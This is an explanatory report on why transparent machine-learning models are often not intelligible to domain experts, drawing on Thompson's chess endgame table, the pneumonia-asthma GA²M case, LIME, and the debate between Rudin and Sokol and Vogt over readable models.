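# Transparency and intelligibility in machine learning: why specialists often cannot use what a model shows them

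## What a model shows and what a specialist needs

A machine-learning model learns from past examples to predict something about new ones. It is transparent if people can inspect its workings, and intelligible to a given person if that person can understand it. Doctors, social workers and chemists now work with the predictions of such models, though most of them have no training in machine learning. Researchers in explainable AI have built many tools that show how models work. They generally hope that people who can see how a model works will understand it and use it well.

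That hope can fail even when everything is visible. One of the clearest examples comes from chess and predates the current technology.

### Thompson's table

At a 1977 conference in Toronto, Kenneth Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, presented a chess program that played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few special positions, and chess masters ordinarily do so against any opponent. According to Michie and Johnston's *The Creative Computer* (1984), Thompson lacked a complete set of rules for the ending, so he had the computer work out the best move in each of about four million possible positions and store the results in a table. Each entry gives the move to make in one position.

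The construction is easy to follow. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recalls how Thompson explained it to him. The program lists every legal arrangement of the four pieces and marks with a zero those in which one side is already checkmated. It takes back one move from each of these, which yields the positions where a player can mate at once, and marks them with a one. A position gets a two if every legal move from it leads to a position marked one, because the player whose turn it is cannot escape. The program then keeps working backwards in the same way. The highest mark was 61 half-moves, so the queen's side never needs more than 31 moves to win. (Friedel gives 1.9 million positions and a date in the early 1980s. The lower count may simply ignore which side is to move.)

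Thompson invited two International Masters at the conference, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to try to win with the queen against his program. They failed many times, although every position was winning. Players learn never to separate king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection, but the program repeatedly separated them whenever that delayed defeat the longest. Berliner and Day asked for the strategy behind this, but neither Thompson nor his program could explain it, and the answer was always "It's in the table."

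Thompson hid nothing, but each entry in the table gives a move without indicating why it helps towards mate. Van Emden and Vellino identify this as the difficulty in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Masters think about an ending in terms of goals, risks and tactical ideas, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and the table contains none of these concepts. Michie and Johnston call the missing part a "conceptual interface".

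Seeing a model, understanding it and acting on it are therefore three different things. Anyone could have inspected the table, but understanding it would have required at least the ability to anticipate the program's moves and explain their purpose, which the two masters could not do. A player could have won every game by copying moves from the table without understanding the ending any better. It is just as common to understand a model's output but be unable to act on it. A doctor may see that a patient's risk score is high because the patient is eighty, and be unable to do anything with that information.

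Copying is safe in Thompson's case because the exhaustive calculation rules out errors. A machine-learning model generalises from a limited set of examples and is sometimes wrong. Unlike a chess player with a perfect table, the specialist therefore has to judge when to follow the model, which is a reason to want to understand it.

Experts might still have been able to learn from the table. Michie and Johnston describe some games at a conference, where nobody tested what Berliner and Day might have learned with time. Friedel recalls a 14-year-old house guest, the future grandmaster Peter Leko, who failed against the computer. Overnight, Leko worked out the winning method in his head, and he then played it flawlessly. The story is about one very gifted boy and was written down decades later, but it suggests that experts can sometimes supply the missing concepts themselves.

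Showing people more may not help them. A chess program that searches ahead, instead of looking moves up in a table, can print every line of play it considered, but Michie and Johnston pointed out that the record might run to a hundred million positions. They compared this with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where they said the operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and print-outs overwhelmed them. They used the term "human window" for the narrow band between the bare table and the endless print-out, where a program's memory and reasoning are on a human scale. They wanted designers to keep systems for air traffic control or air defence inside that band, even if the systems performed somewhat worse, so that the people in charge could question a decision and reject it. They saw no harm in a black box for a program that only schedules jobs and does it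 well.

In *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) apply the same idea to machine learning. One of their examples is a tool that looks for Covid-19 in chest X-rays and gives its reasons in radiologists' terms, such as a low probability of "air-space opacification", meaning cloudy patches in the lung. A senior radiologist reviewed 30 of these explanations and judged 13 of them incomplete or incorrect. He objected that one left out a cloudy patch in the upper right lung. Srinvasan and colleagues take such objections as evidence that the explanations were intelligible, since nobody can refute a reason without understanding it. Berliner and Day were given no reasons that they could refute. The test shows that a reader understood the explanation, but not that the reader's objection was correct. A second radiologist rejected a different set of explanations.

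### Models, predictions and explanations

Most of these models come from supervised learning. As Lipton (2018) describes it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a learning algorithm takes in a large collection of past cases with known outcomes and produces a model that can assign an outcome to a new case. Suppose a hospital wants to know which new patients will need intensive care within two days. Its developers train a model on the records of several thousand former patients. Each record contains features, which are input variables such as age, breathing rate and blood oxygen, together with what happened to the patient. Mrs Hale, an invented new patient, is 71 and is breathing 28 times a minute. The model's output for her, called the prediction, is 35 per cent. What to do about the prediction is a separate decision, which the hospital may leave to the doctor or settle by a rule, such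 as calling the intensive care team for anyone above 30 per cent.

A model of this kind captures correlations, whatever their source. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on this set might learn to label everything orange a basketball, and would still score well on similar new pictures. Mrs Hale's doctor similarly worries that the figure of 35 per cent might reflect some accident of record-keeping rather than the state of her lungs, and cannot tell which from the number alone.

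Developers can put several kinds of display in front of the doctor. If the model is simple enough in form, the display can be the model itself. An additive model computes a score by adding up one term for each feature:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + f₃(blood oxygen) + …

A standard formula then turns the score into a probability. Because each term depends on only one feature, developers can plot it as a curve, called a shape function. The curve for breathing rate might be flat up to 20 breaths a minute and then rise. The doctor can find Mrs Hale's rate of 28 on the axis and read off how much it adds to her score.

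Many models are too complicated to plot in this way, but a separate method can explain them after training. These are called post-hoc explanations. One kind, a feature attribution, lists how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. It might start from an average patient's risk of 15 per cent, add 12 points for Mrs Hale's breathing rate, 6 for her age and 5 for her low blood oxygen, and subtract 3 for her normal blood pressure, giving a risk of 35 per cent. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among the features.

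If a second model reads Mrs Hale's chest X-ray, the doctor will usually see a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the region that most influenced the prediction. The map might show red over the lower right lung, but the doctor still has to work out what in that region mattered. A counterfactual shows how the prediction would change if an input were different. For example, if she had been breathing 20 times a minute, the prediction would have been 21 per cent. The doctor might also see similar past cases, such as the five patients whose records most resemble hers, three of whom went to intensive care. A related technique finds the training cases that most influenced the prediction, which may not resemble hers at all.

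Some of these displays are more reliable descriptions of the model than others. The curves describe an additive model completely, for every patient, because they are the model. The post-hoc methods above usually describe one prediction at a time, and may do so inaccurately. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, distinguish this accuracy, which they call fidelity, from whether a person can follow the explanation. Mrs Hale's doctor could find the list of numbers clear and still misunderstand the model. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, note that some methods can give quite different explanations for similar predictions about similar cases.

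Even an accurate display may not give the doctor everything she needs to decide whether to move Mrs Hale tonight. She may know that a nurse counted the 28 breaths just after Mrs Hale had walked back from the bathroom. She can use the curve to work out what the score would have been at a slower breathing rate, but whether to discount the reading is a medical judgement she has to make herself.

### Where the words come from

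The term "intelligibility" comes from the study of how people use computers. Vaughan and Wallach trace it to a 2001 paper by Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, and to work that Brian Lim and Anind Dey began publishing with a colleague in 2009. This research concerned context-aware computing, in which devices sense their surroundings and act on what they sense. For example, a phone might silence itself in a meeting without its owner knowing why. In 2012 Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke brought the word into machine learning with their "intelligible models", which were additive models of the kind just described. The emphasis shifted slightly, from a user who understands a device to a model with a certain mathematical form. Vaughan and Wallach prefer the term for its older emphasis on the particular people who need to understand.

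To clarify the vocabulary, Lipton divides transparency into three notions, and the division is still useful. One of them, simulatability, applies to the model as a whole. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree therefore fails the test, however simple each step is, and that a compact neural network could do better. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for a single prediction, because a tree may have an enormous number of branches while the path for any one patient is short.

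Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. Lipton puts Lou and his co-authors' use of "intelligibility" in this category. This rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed features. Even an intuitive weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine. A doctor who read that weight as the effect of the vaccine would be badly wrong.

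Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

Thompson's table meets most of Lipton's standards for transparency. Nobody could hold its four million entries in mind, but anyone can look one up, each entry has a plain meaning in chess terms, and the method of construction is fully understood. None of this helped Berliner and Day, so a model can be transparent in most of Lipton's senses and still not help the person using it.

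Other authors define these terms differently, and many use them interchangeably. The European Commission's expert group on AI made "explainability" one component of transparency, and Vaughan and Wallach keep this scheme but replace "explainability" with "intelligibility". Markus and colleagues include intelligibility, comprehensibility and understandability under "interpretability", and they call a model transparent only if it is interpretable by itself, a standard Thompson's table would hardly meet.

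This report uses "transparent" in a weaker sense, for a model whose workings, or information about them, are open to inspection, whether or not anyone can make sense of them. A model is intelligible to a given person, as the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal define it, if that person understands it well enough to predict how it responds to changes and to correct it. A specialist, or domain expert, is someone trained in the field that uses the prediction, such as a radiologist, and usually not in machine learning. It is then an empirical question whether specialists understand a transparent model or make better decisions with it.

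## Weld and Bansal's account of intelligible AI

Weld and Bansal's *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), which *Communications of the ACM* published in June 2019, surveys methods and makes an argument about what people need from a model. It starts by observing that a high score on past cases is not enough. The score may leave out something that matters, as when a hiring model is accurate but breaks the law, or new cases may differ from the old ones. Somebody therefore has to be able to check and correct the model. Weld and Bansal want developers to use a readable model wherever one is accurate enough, and otherwise to give people a simplified account of the model that they can question.

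### Predicting and correcting

Weld and Bansal define a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Mrs Hale's doctor should be able to predict how the model's output would change if her breathing slowed from 28 to 20 breaths a minute. If that response is medically wrong, the doctor should also be able to change how the model treats breathing rate.

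Weld and Bansal judge a model's intelligibility by whether a person can answer "what-if" questions, also called counterfactual questions, about how its output would change if the input were different. They prefer this to the more familiar test of simulatability, which is whether a person can work out the output for a given input. Their reason comes from how philosophers analyse explanation. To explain an event is to say something about its causes, and one way to decide whether one thing caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. Their example is a model that judges whether a text is favourable by adding up a weight for each word. With thousands of words, nobody could work out the total unaided, but anyone can look at the weight for "dreadful" and see which way the score would move if the writer had left that word out. A person who can simulate a model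 can also answer what-if questions, by simulating it twice, but someone who can answer those questions may not be able to simulate the model.

The definition is easier to meet than simulatability in this respect but harder in another, since someone who can run a model in her head may be unable to change it. It also leaves open whether looking up an answer counts as predicting it. If it does, Thompson's chess table satisfies the first half of the definition, because a player could look up the best move before and after shifting the rook one square, and so answer any what-if question without understanding the ending. So does any black box that a user can run twice. The definition is useful only if people have to predict the change from what they already know about the model.

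The answer people want when they ask "why" also depends on what they expected instead. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, gives such questions the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, which people often leave unstated. Suppose Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That reason answers someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but it doesn't help someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

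Weld and Bansal give the example of a classifier that labels a picture an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. The colour explains the label to a user who expected a different bird, but a user who wondered about blue denim trousers needs to be told about the wings and beak. The best explanation depends on the foil, the alternative the user has in mind, which varies with expertise. A model that only answers yes or no avoids this problem because each answer has only one alternative.

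To choose among intelligible models, Weld and Bansal use the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. A speaker should be truthful, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant and be clear. Weld and Bansal cite Tania Lombrozo's finding that people prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more probable, and Derek Koehler's finding that explaining a claim makes people think it more likely. An explanation designed to satisfy its reader could therefore lead people to accept a wrong prediction, which is a reason to insist on truthfulness. They ask whether explanations should persuade people or educate them, but do not answer the question.

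### The pneumonia model

Their main example of a readable model is the GA²M, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, introduced it because ordinary additive models were much less accurate than models that let features interact. They added a small number of terms that each depend on two features:

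score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is a shape function, and each fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of features. Developers can draw each pair term as a coloured grid. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability.

The case that Weld and Bansal build on began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which simply adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher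 risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

The researchers were also training a less accurate model made of if-then rules. It produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, according to Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account for the American scientific society AAAS. When the researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner.

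The rule described past patients accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried more about similar patterns that no rule had revealed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy, because the researchers could read its weights and change the one for asthma.

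Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, a more complex method, at 0.846. It too gave asthmatics a lower risk. Reading the model revealed that it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original researchers had feared patterns of this kind but had not noticed these two.

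An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. A physician in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) used a graphical tool to make the first edit. Weld and Bansal suggest another repair, adding the missing feature. If the records also showed whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, a retrained model would probably associate the specialist's care with lower risk and asthma with higher risk.

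Neither repair is certain to give the true risk of untreated asthma. Zero is a neutral guess, and the accuracy of a redrawn curve depends on the doctor's judgement. Retraining can separate the effect of asthma from that of its treatment only if the records include enough asthmatics who did not get prompt care, and Weld and Bansal do not report trying it. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited version correct for an insurer, who presumably wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get.

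The asthma term showed the pattern, but the doctors had to explain it from their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics, because none of the 46 features records intensive care.

The effect of an edit is also harder to predict than it looks from the curve. Suppose an asthmatic patient's terms add up to −1.8, including −0.4 for asthma. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) gives a risk of death of 14.2 per cent. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the score rises to −1.4 and the risk to 19.8 per cent. For a younger, otherwise healthy asthmatic with a score of −4.4, the same edit raises the score to −4.0 and the risk from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent. The odds of dying rise by the same factor for both patients, about 1.5, but a doctor who admits everyone above a 15 per cent risk would now admit the first patient but not the second.

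The curve therefore shows how much the score changes, but the change in risk also depends on the patient's total score. The user must still do some of the simulation that the what-if test seemed to avoid. The screen can display the total, but log-odds are awkward even for experts. For example, Caruana and colleagues write that six terms adding more than 1.5 to one patient's score triple the odds of a return to hospital, but the correct factor is about 4.5.

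### When readable models mislead

Weld and Bansal concede that a GA²M does not help readers who do not know what its terms mean. Even a doctor could easily misunderstand the heart rates in the pneumonia records. A rate of zero means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and 91 per cent of the patients have this value. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the part of the curve that covers the normal range is based on no data.

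Readers can also agree on what a curve shows but disagree about the reason for it. In the pneumonia model, risk falls after age 100. Weld and Bansal suggest doctors may treat centenarians more aggressively. Caruana and colleagues suspect the drop is not real, because the data include very few patients over 95.

Weld and Bansal also acknowledge that a model can have too many terms to inspect. Forty-six features make 1,035 possible pairs, of which training kept ten. But Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could study them all, so the researchers sort the terms for each patient by how much each adds to the predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the top four terms all count previous hospital stays. The list explains that prediction, but reading it is not the same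 as inspecting the whole model, which is how the asthma problem was found. A term that wrongly lowers a patient's predicted risk, as asthma did, would be near the bottom of the list.

With more than two possible outcomes, a reader can misjudge even the direction of a change. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, still describes decomposability as being able to analyse parts such as shape functions independently. Weld and Bansal had doubted whether this would work for several outcomes, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, showed that it does not, at least for curves as developers usually draw them. Such a model has one score F for each outcome, with its own set of curves, and turns the K scores into probabilities:

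P(outcome k) = exp(Fₖ) / (exp(F₁) + … + exp(F_K))

If every outcome's score rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. Developers can therefore add any function of a feature to all of that feature's curves without changing any prediction. Suppose one set of curves shows a change in birthweight raising the scores of three equally likely outcomes by 1, 2 and 3. A set showing changes of −1, 0 and +1 describes the same model. With either set, the probabilities become 9, 24 and 67 per cent, so the first outcome becomes much less likely even though its curve rises in the first set.

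Zhang and colleagues drew six versions of a toy model that make identical predictions, even though their curves variously all rise, all fall or swing up and down. They also showed a medical expert the curves of a real model that predicts 12 outcomes for newborn babies: survival, death from each of ten specific causes, and death from any other cause. The expert found the curves misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues choose, from all the equivalent drawings, the smoothest one in which each curve rises and falls with the average predicted probability of its outcome. Redrawing the newborn model's curves this way changed none of its predictions but showed, for example, that the smallest babies are less likely than others to die in accidents.

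A harder problem is that equally accurate models can show different patterns in the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) used several algorithms to train additive models to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Six of the models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Race made almost no difference to the predictions of one of these models and a large difference to those of another. Longer jail stays steeply raised the predicted risk in the second model but had no effect in a third. The model that seemed to ignore race came from an algorithm that concentrates on a few strong features. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can still carry the effect of race through a correlated feature, such as postcode, where a reader would not notice it.

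Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain how such differences can arise. If two features always have the same value, training can put all the weight on either one without changing the predictions. When features overlap only partly, many models can still be nearly equally accurate. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one, and being more cautious about calling such models interpretable.

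This is consistent with Weld and Bansal's definition, because each set of two-outcome curves correctly describes how its own model responds. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about patients from the curves, as Caruana and colleagues did. If training had shifted the effect of asthma onto a correlated feature such as wheezing, the asthma term would have looked harmless and deleting it would have changed little.

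### Explaining a model that nobody can read

GA²Ms suit problems with a moderate number of features that are meaningful to people. Images, sound and text can involve millions of features, and Weld and Bansal expected developers to keep using neural networks for these because they perform much better. Explaining a network then requires replacing it with something simpler, because a complete trace of the calculation for even one image would be accurate but impossible to follow. Any simplification leaves out part of what the network does, a conflict Weld and Bansal call the trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity. Interviewed for Davey's *Explainable AI* (2017), Weld said that every explanation relies on simplifying assumptions and that judging which ones are acceptable is tricky, since different audiences want different levels of detail.

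One way to simplify is to explain a single prediction at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this for any model, without looking inside it. Suppose that a classifier has labelled an online post as being about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME then works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the terms of the explanation, which for text are the presence or absence of each word.
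2. The program makes thousands of copies of the post with randomly chosen words deleted.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the predicted probability.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original post.
5. It fits a simple linear model to these weighted results, using no more than a set number of words, such as six or ten.
6. The user sees those words, each with a number for how strongly it counted for or against the label.

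In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The first part measures how badly g imitates the original model f on copies close to the post, where π gives the weights:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a copy in the form the classifier takes, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of which words are present. The second part, Ω, measures how complicated g is, so the formula includes both sides of Weld and Bansal's trade-off.

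Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that correctly classified 94 per cent of the test posts. One explanation consisted largely of words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57 per cent.

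To measure LIME's fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that relied on at most ten known features for any prediction, and it found more than 90 per cent of these features. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but a large neural network has no such list of known features to check an explanation against. LIME's random sampling is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

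The first step is to choose the terms, which Weld and Bansal call the explanatory vocabulary. This choice matters more than it may seem. Single pixels mean nothing to people, so for images Ribeiro and colleagues used an existing program to divide each picture into patches of similar pixels. They then greyed out patches, just as they deleted words from text. In one test they deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When the classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, the explanation highlighted patches of the snowy background. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did. Patches would not help explain a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, since the tint is in every patch.

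The program that cuts up the picture also has no information about how the classifier decides. Developers who have access to a network's internals can look for parts that respond to recognisable things, such as edges or textures. Another group trained a bird classifier together with a system that writes captions explaining the classifications. One caption identified a bird as a Laysan albatross because of its hooked yellow beak, white neck and black back. Some captions mentioned details that were not in the picture. Weld and Bansal add that some features a network relies on, such as subtle textures, may have no satisfying description in words.

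Their definition also requires that the user be able to correct the model, so even a faithful explanation in familiar words meets only the first half of it. A user can correct a GA²M by editing its curves, whereas editing a LIME explanation changes only the simplified copy of the model. Suppose a LIME explanation lists asthma as lowering Mrs Hale's risk, and her doctor crosses it out. The network has no asthma term to delete. Its response to asthma may be spread over thousands of weights that also serve other purposes, and the explanation applies only to patients much like her. Many different changes to the network would fit the doctor's correction, and they would affect other patients differently.

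Weld and Bansal think a general solution is unlikely, but they expect methods for particular kinds of model. In one easy case, Ribeiro and colleagues had already asked online workers to mark irrelevant words in LIME's explanations of the religion classifier, then retrained it without those words. Its accuracy on the web pages improved. This worked because the words in the explanation were also the classifier's features, unlike the patches of a picture used to explain an image classifier.

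### Explanation as a conversation

Weld and Bansal would handle the trade-off by letting users ask follow-up questions. Each reply can then be short, and users can keep asking until they are satisfied that the explanation leaves out nothing important. The table lists the follow-ups Weld and Bansal propose, with invented examples from Mrs Hale's doctor.

| Follow-up | What the doctor might ask | How the system could respond |
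|---|---|---|
| Change the foil | Why does the X-ray suggest pneumonia and not heart failure? | Explain the difference between those two outcomes |
| Ask for more detail | What matters among women over 65? | Fit a more detailed explanation to that group |
| Ask for the rationale | Which past patients led to this prediction? | Show the most influential training cases |
| Test the sensitivity | What is the smallest change that would bring her risk below 30 per cent? | Search for that change |
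| Change the vocabulary | Can the explanation include her need for oxygen? | Add that feature to the explanation |
| Alter the case | What if she were breathing 20 times a minute? | Run the model again |
| Adjust the model | Can it ignore breathing rates measured just after a walk? | Change the model's features, data or curves |

Weld and Bansal illustrate the idea with an imagined exchange about a classifier that tells dogs from fish. It correctly labels a picture as a fish, but LIME's explanation makes the user suspect that the classifier is relying on the background. The user asks for the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. These contain sea anemones, but they also suggest that the system recognises clownfish. To make sure, the user erases the background and runs the classifier again.

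A user can rely on some replies more than others. Running the original model on an altered case involves no simplification, so it can show that an earlier explanation was wrong. A more detailed explanation is still an approximation, and adjusting the model requires carrying the user's correction back into the original model, which is an unsolved problem. Weld and Bansal described such a system but did not build one, and they left later user studies to test whether it helps people.

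A conversation also depends on the user knowing what to ask. In the pneumonia project, people found the asthma rule in a list they could read, without having asked about asthma. A doctor who questions a neural network one patient at a time might never think to ask what it would predict if an asthmatic patient did not have asthma.

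## Whether intelligibility belongs to the model or to its reader

Weld and Bansal define intelligibility by what a person can do with a model, so one model could be intelligible to a statistician and not to a nurse. Many researchers nevertheless call a model "interpretable" without saying to whom, as though interpretability were a fact about the model, like its number of features. If a model's form makes it intelligible, developers only have to choose the right form. But if intelligibility depends on the reader, they have to find out what each group of users knows and wants, and a display that works in one hospital may fail in the next.

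### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known argument for putting the model's form first is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For decisions such as whether to grant bail, she wants developers to build models that people can read instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A readable model should fit what people in the field already know. For example, developers might force the predicted risk to rise with a feature that experts know to be harmful, or make the model obey the laws of physics. When the data are a table of meaningful features, they usually limit the number of features or rules in the model.

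Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as a training problem:

minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Penalty(f), subject to constraints on f

Here f is the model, the zᵢ are the n past cases, and the loss measures the model's mistakes on them. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to read, and C sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for readability. If the penalty counts rules and C is 0.01, training adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

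Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in decisions on bail and parole. The CORELS algorithm produced an alternative with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype one in a hundred, more than half the forms will contain a mistake (about 73 per cent, if the mistakes are independent). A judge who reads the three rules can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

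She objects that post-hoc explanations cannot match a black box in every case, because an explanation that did could replace it. Any explanation that people need must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader does not know which.

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race correlates with age and criminal record, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so a linear model might need race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. Saliency maps, by contrast, leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for why a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it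 shows a transverse flute.

This argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model, as ProPublica's did. Other explanations are incomplete but true. For example, Mrs Hale's prediction would have been 21 per cent if she had been breathing 20 times a minute. That statement leaves out nearly everything about the model, but anyone can confirm it by running the model again. Rudin's objection that such statements do not help people combine a prediction with information from outside the database may show that they are less useful, but not that they are false.

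One of Rudin's own examples also suggests that explanations have some value. Researchers noticed that a neural network was relying on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed this. If so, an imperfect explanation can be good enough to find faults in a model, though a doctor might still be unwise to rely on it for one patient. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues further that approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, a claim that only experiments can settle.

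Rudin gives the reader some role. Her definition includes models whose form makes them "useful to someone", and she says no single definition could serve every field. Rudin and colleagues expect developers to revise their definition of interpretability with domain experts, sometimes several times, and concede that a model that solves the training problem may still not be interpretable enough to use. A penalty on the number of rules is only a guess about what readers will find easy.

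### What a reader has to add

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, agree with Rudin that medicine needs models of this kind, but they argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension and not sufficient. Engineers may be able to read a model that means nothing to the people who use it. Sokol and Vogt express the missing part in a formula:

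Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context)

The vertical bar means "given", as it does in probability, but the formula can't be used to calculate anything. According to the formula, understanding comes from reasoning about transparent information in light of a context. Either a person or a program can do the reasoning. Sokol and Flach, who devised the formula, used the term "Background Knowledge" in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021). Sokol and Vogt replaced it with "Context", which also covers the situation in which people use the model.

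A decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of questions, shows why the reasoning matters. A doctor can understand a tree that reaches each prediction after three yes-or-no questions and has eight possible endings. With twenty questions before each prediction, the tree can have more than a million endings, which is too many for anyone to take in, even though the tree is just as transparent. Sokol and Flach suggest using a program to search the large tree for a neighbouring ending with a different prediction. Suppose the last question about Mrs Hale is whether her blood oxygen is below 92 per cent, and the answer "no" leads to an ordinary ward. The program can report to her doctor that a reading of 92 or more would have changed the prediction. This statement is exactly true of the tree because the program took it from the tree itself.

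Sokol and Vogt's other example is a short linear model built on embeddings, which are numbers that a neural network computes from raw data and that seldom correspond to anything people have a name for. Such a model might be:

score = 1.4 × z₁₇ − 0.8 × z₄₂ + 0.3 × z₁₀₃

Mrs Hale's doctor could do this sum on paper, and she can see that raising z₁₇ by one adds 1.4 to the score. But she doesn't know what z₁₇ measures, and a slower breathing rate might change all three numbers. So the model passes Weld and Bansal's what-if test for questions about z₁₇ but fails it for questions about breathing, which are the ones she would ask. Sokol and Vogt think reasoning offers little help here. Somebody would first have to translate the numbers into medical terms.

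Readers can also misunderstand a decision tree with familiar features. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and co-authors, who asked people to pick the most important feature in a drawing of a tree. People tended to choose the feature in the tree's first question. That can be wrong, because a feature that appears further down in many branches may affect more predictions.

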